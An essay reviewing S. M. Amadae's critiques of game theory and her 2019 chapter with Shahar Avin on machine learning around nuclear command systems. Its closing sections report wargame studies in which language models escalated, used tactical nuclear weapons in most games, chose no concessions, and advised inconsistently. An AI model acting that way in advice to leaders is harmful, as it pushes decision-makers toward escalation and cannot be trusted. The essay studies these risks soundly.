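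Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, explains the principle behind this reply. Binmore separates modelling a game from analysing it. He holds that sympathy, guilt and commitment all belong in the payoffs at the modelling stage, and that nobody may add them afterwards to escape the result. Lehtinen accepts this, and agrees that somebody who cooperates was not in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, but rejects Binmore's further claim that payoffs simply record what people choose, so that players in the dilemma defect by definition. Lehtinen objects that players never choose directly among all four outcomes, so their play cannot reveal how they rank them. Asking what Ann would do if she already knew Ben's move does not solve this, because she would then be in a different situation from the game.

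Amadae gives two answers to Binmore, one better than the other. The first is that applied game theorists don't do what he recommends. They start from prison terms, dollars or weapons, write down a Prisoner's Dilemma, and tell Ann to defect. I don't see how Binmore's reply can defend them.

If the payoffs must already include everything Ann cares about, nobody can tell from the dollar amounts alone whether she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. For the same reason, nobody can tell from warhead counts alone whether two superpowers are in one.

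Her second answer is that guilt cannot enter the payoffs even in principle, because players in a game judge outcomes without regard to how they came about. That is too strong. She herself quotes Roger Myerson's definition of a prize as a complete specification of everything the decision-maker cares about, and under that definition "4 by breaking my word" can be a different prize from "4 honestly". But the usual way of measuring utilities does not work for guilt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities by offering people gambles, and Amadae notes that the outcomes could equally well come from the roll of a die. A die roll can determine whether Ann gets money or a prison term, but it cannot bring about the outcome of her having broken her word, since only she can do that.

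A few cases challenge the mathematics itself. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The expected utility of the toss is the average of two equal numbers, so it cannot be higher than either. Counting "won in a fair toss" as a separate outcome can save the theory, but this has the same weakness as Riker's term for duty. Amadae doesn't pursue this argument. She calls game theory "impeccable as an abstract analytic system", and her best arguments are against the way people apply it.

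### Two repairs

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that Ann is rational even if her payoffs really are 4 and 3. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the higher payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if everyone defected. If people can read each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers get 3 from one another, while straightforward maximisers find no partners and get 1.

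People can only partly tell whether someone else is a constrained or a straightforward maximiser, so the result depends on how often they make mistakes. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward ones. If two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20 per cent of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.3. If straightforward maximisers instead fool constrained ones half the time, the averages are 1.55 and 1.75, so straightforward maximisers do better.

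Critics object that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. Once Ben has cooperated, Ann no longer needs her disposition to secure his cooperation, and she still gains more by defecting. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before the time comes to drink. As with deterrence, Kavka thought a rational person could not form the intention.

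Amadae writes that Gauthier reached the same conclusion, but this misses a distinction he drew in 1994. He held that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Ann meets this test because she gets 3 by keeping her promise and would have had 1 if no promises had been exchanged. A president who retaliates after deterrence has failed does not meet it, because he ends up worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier's test therefore helps with promises but does not solve the credibility problem of mutual assured destruction.

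The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden instead proposed that people can reason as a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part. In the dilemma, team reasoners cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 6, against 4 if one defects and 2 if both do. Team reasoning also settles a simpler game, in which two people each choose High or Low and get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Both should obviously choose High, but standard theory counts both matches as equilibria and gives no reason to choose High over Low. A team reasoner chooses High because the pair does best when both choose it.

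Sugden added that a person has reason to act for the team only if she can expect the others to do so too, which protects her from exploitation. Amadae is sympathetic to team reasoning, but reports a worry among game theorists about how the team will divide what it wins. She replies that people can agree on a division and stick to it. This reply relies on promising, which team reasoning doesn't fully explain. Ann and Ben could cooperate as a team without promising anything, and people keep promises to strangers and rivals who aren't on their team.

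### Amadae's own use of game theory

Amadae does not object to game theory as a modelling tool, and has used it to study discrimination. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) simulated 200 agents in two groups, Reds and Blues, who meet in random pairs and play Hawk–Dove over a resource worth V = 10. Two Doves share the resource equally, while a Hawk who meets a Dove takes all of it. Two Hawks fight and lose a total of C, so each gets (V − C)/2. An agent who expects the other side to play Hawk with probability p does best with Hawk if p is below V/C, and with Dove if p is above it.

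The agents remember how members of the other group have treated them and choose the best reply. They have no memories at their first meeting, so in the basic version they play Hawk with probability V/C, which favours neither side. Amadae and Watts varied the Reds' share of the population from 10 to 90 per cent and V/C from 0.1 to 0.9, and ran each of the 81 combinations 2,000 times. In the end one group always plays Hawk against the other, which always gives way. The majority tends to win when C, the cost of fighting, is above 20, and the minority when it is below 20. When C is exactly 20, or the groups are equal in size, neither has an advantage.

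The cause is that the two groups learn at different speeds. Members of a group with 10 per cent of the population meet outsiders in about nine rounds out of ten, while members of the majority do so in about one. Suppose everyone starts by playing Hawk or Dove with equal probability. If C is 50, V/C is 0.2, and an opponent who plays Hawk half the time is too dangerous to fight. The minority learns this first and turns to Dove, and the majority then learns that it can safely play Hawk. If C is 12.5, V/C is 0.8 and fighting is worth the risk, so the minority, which learns faster, settles on Hawk first.

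The result depends on the agents' opening moves. When all agents open with Hawk, the majority wins at almost every cost of conflict, and when all open with Dove, the minority usually wins. If the agents instead open with the best reply to an opponent they expect to play Hawk half the time, the main finding reverses over most of the range of costs, and minorities gain when conflict is costly. In all cases, either group would do better by opening more aggressively, and when both do so equally, the majority tends to gain more.

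These agents are not prejudiced, and they do not understand the custom they are helping to create. The model is therefore a fair illustration of Amadae's complaint about mindless rationality, and it also uses the theory she criticises. It also reveals a gap in team reasoning. A Hawk and a Dove together get 10, the same as two Doves, so a team would need a rule of fairness as well as a concern for its total to have a reason to prefer sharing to domination.

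## Machine learning around nuclear command systems: the 2019 chapter with Shahar Avin

In 2018 Amadae argued that nuclear planners had a use for decisions that a computer could make. A year later she and Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, wrote about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Earlier writers had mostly worried about such software in command systems and in the weapons. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) consider less obvious places, such as the satellites that relay images, the simulators on which planners test strategies, and the networks that bring officials their news.

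The chapter appeared in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Its contributors broadly agreed that the main danger was that armed forces would overlook the limits of existing software, which can fail badly when conditions differ slightly from those it was trained on.

### What a deterrent has to protect

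Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems through which a leader learns of an attack and sends orders to the forces. The wider term NC4ISR also covers the supporting computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

Avin and Amadae use a concept from computer security, the trusted computing base, to decide which of these systems matter. A system's trusted computing base is everything in it that enforces its security policy. For nuclear deterrence, the policy is the always/never requirement. Authorised people must always be able to detect an attack that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch one. Any system whose failure would break either rule is part of the trusted computing base, so early-warning satellites are included even though they can't fire anything.

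Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to trace a path from a breach in some outlying system to an unauthorised launch or the blocking of an authorised one. Their case is stronger on how a breach affects leaders' confidence. A government may make reckless threats if it doesn't know its forces are impaired, or strike early if it wrongly fears they are.

### Weaknesses a state builds into its own systems

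A standard way to protect a computer is to give attackers fewer ways to reach it, for example by disconnecting it from every network. But software that acts on its own in complicated situations needs many inputs, so more autonomous systems are harder to isolate.

Machine learning makes systems harder to inspect. A programmer can read a written rule and look for mistakes in it, but nobody can check a trained model this way because its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers. This was true in 2019, and the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, still calls the inner workings of advanced systems generally incomprehensible to people. Trained models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an opponent has designed to make a model reliably go wrong, such as an image that makes it mistake one object for another.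 By 2019 researchers had studied these for several years without finding a robust defence.

A warning system can also go wrong without an opponent. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American command computer, which then showed an attack. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a good training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have recognized the false alarm.

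The chapter's other concern is entanglement, the use of the same systems for both nuclear and conventional forces. For example, a country in a conventional war might disable an enemy satellite to hinder the enemy's tanks and aircraft, perhaps without knowing that the satellite also carries messages for nuclear forces. The enemy may then conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Entangled systems also tend to get less security scrutiny because people don't think of them as nuclear.

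### Cheaper attacks by others

A state that keeps machine learning out of its own systems still faces opponents who use it. No computer is perfectly secure, so defenders try to make attacks too costly or risky to be worthwhile. For instance, if two people must act together to arm a weapon, an attacker has to compromise both. If the chance of success with each is 1 in 100, independently of the other, the chance of compromising both is 1 in 10,000. A new tool that raises the chance with each person to 1 in 10 raises the chance of compromising both to 1 in 100, a hundredfold increase.

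Avin and Amadae illustrate the danger with two scenarios. In one, a state wants to be able to reliably monitor, degrade or disrupt a rival's NC4ISR. Machine learning lets it work on a larger scale with fewer trained staff and less risk of discovery. In the other, a state tries to influence opinion in a rival country so that the rival's nuclear forces get less money and fewer recruits, or its leaders become less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with nuclear weapons. Here automation makes it cheaper to tailor messages to individuals and to hide where they come from. Both kinds of operation date from the Cold War, and Avin and Amadae claim only that they have become easier.

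Discoveries announced in 2026 are relevant to the first scenario. The chapter lists "cryptographic guarantees" among the protections for NC3 and says that cryptography can, within narrow domains, raise the computing power an attacker needs to astronomical levels. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Without a shortcut, a machine trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If a mathematical discovery cut the search to 2⁶⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in about 13 days.

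In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in several years, but now aim to do so by mid-2027.

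They named no algorithms and did not mention nuclear weapons, so this is not evidence that anyone can forge a launch order. It does show that a discovery can break a cryptographic guarantee for every system that relies on the same mathematics at once, so the chapter's other protections for NC3, such as backups and isolation, are more important than a reader in 2019 might have thought. Avin and Amadae's claim that machine learning gives attackers greater scale and lower costs, but no entirely new capability, now looks too cautious.

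### Threats, prohibitions and norms

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review presented nuclear retaliation as a deterrent to cyberattack. Avin and Amadae give three reasons against this. Threats have not historically stopped spying and other covert action, which cyber operations resemble. Each new trigger for nuclear use is another way for a false alarm to start a war. And the victim of a cyberattack often can't be sure who did it. If investigators name the right culprit nine times out of ten, the chance of blaming the wrong one at least once in ten incidents is 65 per cent.

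The historical argument is the weakest of these, because it is mostly about secret intelligence work. A nuclear threat that doesn't stop spying might still deter a rival from disabling an early-warning system. But the danger of retaliating against the wrong country is enough to make the policy bad.

Avin and Amadae tabulate the protection, detection and response measures that each state can take on its own, in areas ranging from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to public opinion. They want no autonomy or machine learning in NC3, in nuclear intelligence and surveillance, or in decision procedures, including crisis assessment and nuclear planning. They also recommend giving leaders more time to decide. For conventional surveillance, they ask only for a cost–benefit analysis and a full risk assessment. Machine learning may help monitor conventional surveillance systems, personnel,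 infrastructure, suppliers and public opinion.

The prohibition is wider than it looks, because the table classes entangled conventional systems as nuclear, and Avin and Amadae argue that entanglement is common. Many satellites would then fall under the ban, although elsewhere in the chapter a risk assessment is the minimum for such systems. Allowing machine learning for monitoring is also awkward, since an opponent who can fool a trained model can fool one used to detect intruders.

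No state can stop others from using machine learning against it, so Avin and Amadae also propose three international norms:

- States do not target each other's NC4ISR or nuclear personnel.
- States do not turn autonomy and machine learning into weapons, especially for cyberattacks and influence campaigns.
- Nuclear-armed states share cyber-defences and good practice, including the practice of keeping machine learning out of NC4ISR.

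The case for sharing is that a fault in Russia's nuclear command could hurt the United States more than anyone. Schelling made much the same point in 1960, noting that a state might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Amadae criticises Schelling, but they agree on this point.

The norm against targeting is harder to defend. Avin and Amadae assume that states keep nuclear weapons chiefly for stability and security. But a state that prepares to fight and prevail in a nuclear war has good reason to want a way into its enemy's command system. Amadae says the United States prepared for such a war from 1980. If she is right, it might not want this norm.

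Another difficulty, raised by Lin, is that nobody could verify an agreement to limit AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show what code a computer is running, and a cheat could easily disguise the code from inspectors. This is a serious problem for the norm against weaponising machine learning, but much less of one for sharing defences, which benefits both sides even if one cheats elsewhere. Progress on the related question of autonomous weapons has been slow. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN talks ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

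### What governments have promised

Governments have gone further on the narrower matter of deciding to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some such statement.

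Congress adopted a related principle in its defence authorisation act for 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, two former American officials describe how loose these commitments are. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, would not call the statement by Biden and Xi an agreement, only evidence that the two countries share an intent. Chris McGuire recalls that when he suggested a promise of this kind at the White House in 2021, defence officials found it odd that anyone would want AI to make nuclear decisions. He thinks it got into the 2022 policy almost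 because they had more important concerns.

None of this is what Avin and Amadae asked for. Lin imagines an automated chain that runs from radar data to a confident recommendation to attack. A president who then gives the order is "in the loop" but knows only what the software has reported. The American wording at least covers the actions that inform a decision, while the statement with China covers only the decision.

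### Judging each use by its risk

McGuire calls the idea of "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to be of great benefit to early warning, and would reserve only the first decision to use nuclear weapons for a human being. Lin takes a more careful position between his and the chapter's. Since machine learning is another way of programming a computer, it could go wherever computers already are, and that includes the word processor on which an officer writes a report. Lin would therefore judge each use separately, and considers a use less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

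- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Businesses are already developing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
- Some independent safeguard can limit the damage if it fails.

On several uses the two positions are closer than a ban and a checklist might suggest:

| Use of machine learning | Avin and Amadae | Lin |
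|---|---|---|
| Flagging nuclear staff for human review | Allow | Favours |
| Predicting when parts will fail | No explicit ban | Low risk |
| Choosing targets well before a war | Ban | Lower risk, as people have time to check |
| Combining early-warning signals | Ban | Possibly helpful, but could make a false alarm convincing |
| Recommending action in a crisis | Ban | High risk |

Lin's approach is better for ordinary uses, where a general ban would give up real benefits for little safety, but the ban is the safer rule for the systems closest to a launch decision. Lin's six conditions leave out Avin and Amadae's central concern, which is whether an enemy could get at the system or fool it. Adding up the conditions is also a poor guide because they differ so much in weight. An early-warning program might have commercial counterparts, a manual backup and some time for review, and still be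 unacceptable because a mistake could start a nuclear war. Early warning also does badly on Lin's fourth condition, since nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack to check it against.

### Fifteen minutes and an AI adviser

In the University of Cambridge's 2026 article, Amadae said that leaders with only about 15 minutes to decide "might default to AI systems", and that some of these systems tend to favour rapid escalation. Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give considerable support to her claim about escalation.

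In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated wargames. All five escalated to some extent, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

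Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was a set number of turns after which the game ended, so unlike Amadae's 15 minutes, it did not limit the time to think. Deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

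Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended using nuclear weapons far less often. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

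Part of the gap arises because Payne's figures are per game and the benchmark's are per answer. A model with a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. That is still well below his figures, so the format must matter too. His models were playing to win against an opponent, while those in the benchmark were advising a government on one decision. The benchmark is closer to the situation Amadae describes, and its results suggest that the danger is more one of careless threats than of a rush to launch.

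It also shows that the models' advice was inconsistent, which her remark leaves out. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. A leader who asked once could not know that a second try might produce the opposite advice. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

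Neither study had human players for comparison, so they can't show that the models are more warlike than people would be. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national-security experts, in a US-China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players, and say that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that a model used as a referee, deciding the results of moves, can itself create escalation, and argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. This supports the chapter's early concern about simulators, which can shape a war plan years before any crisis.

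Amadae's first claim, that hurried leaders will defer to the machine, is harder to judge because none of these experiments measured whether a leader would follow a model's advice. Lin notes that people often trust computers too much, which is known as automation bias. Vaddi thinks faster analysis could help by giving a president more time to think. If software cut the assessment of an attack from five minutes to one, a president with 15 minutes would have 14 left instead of 10. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could also speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. The four extra minutes would help only if the president used them to question the assessment and someone who could answer was still in the room.
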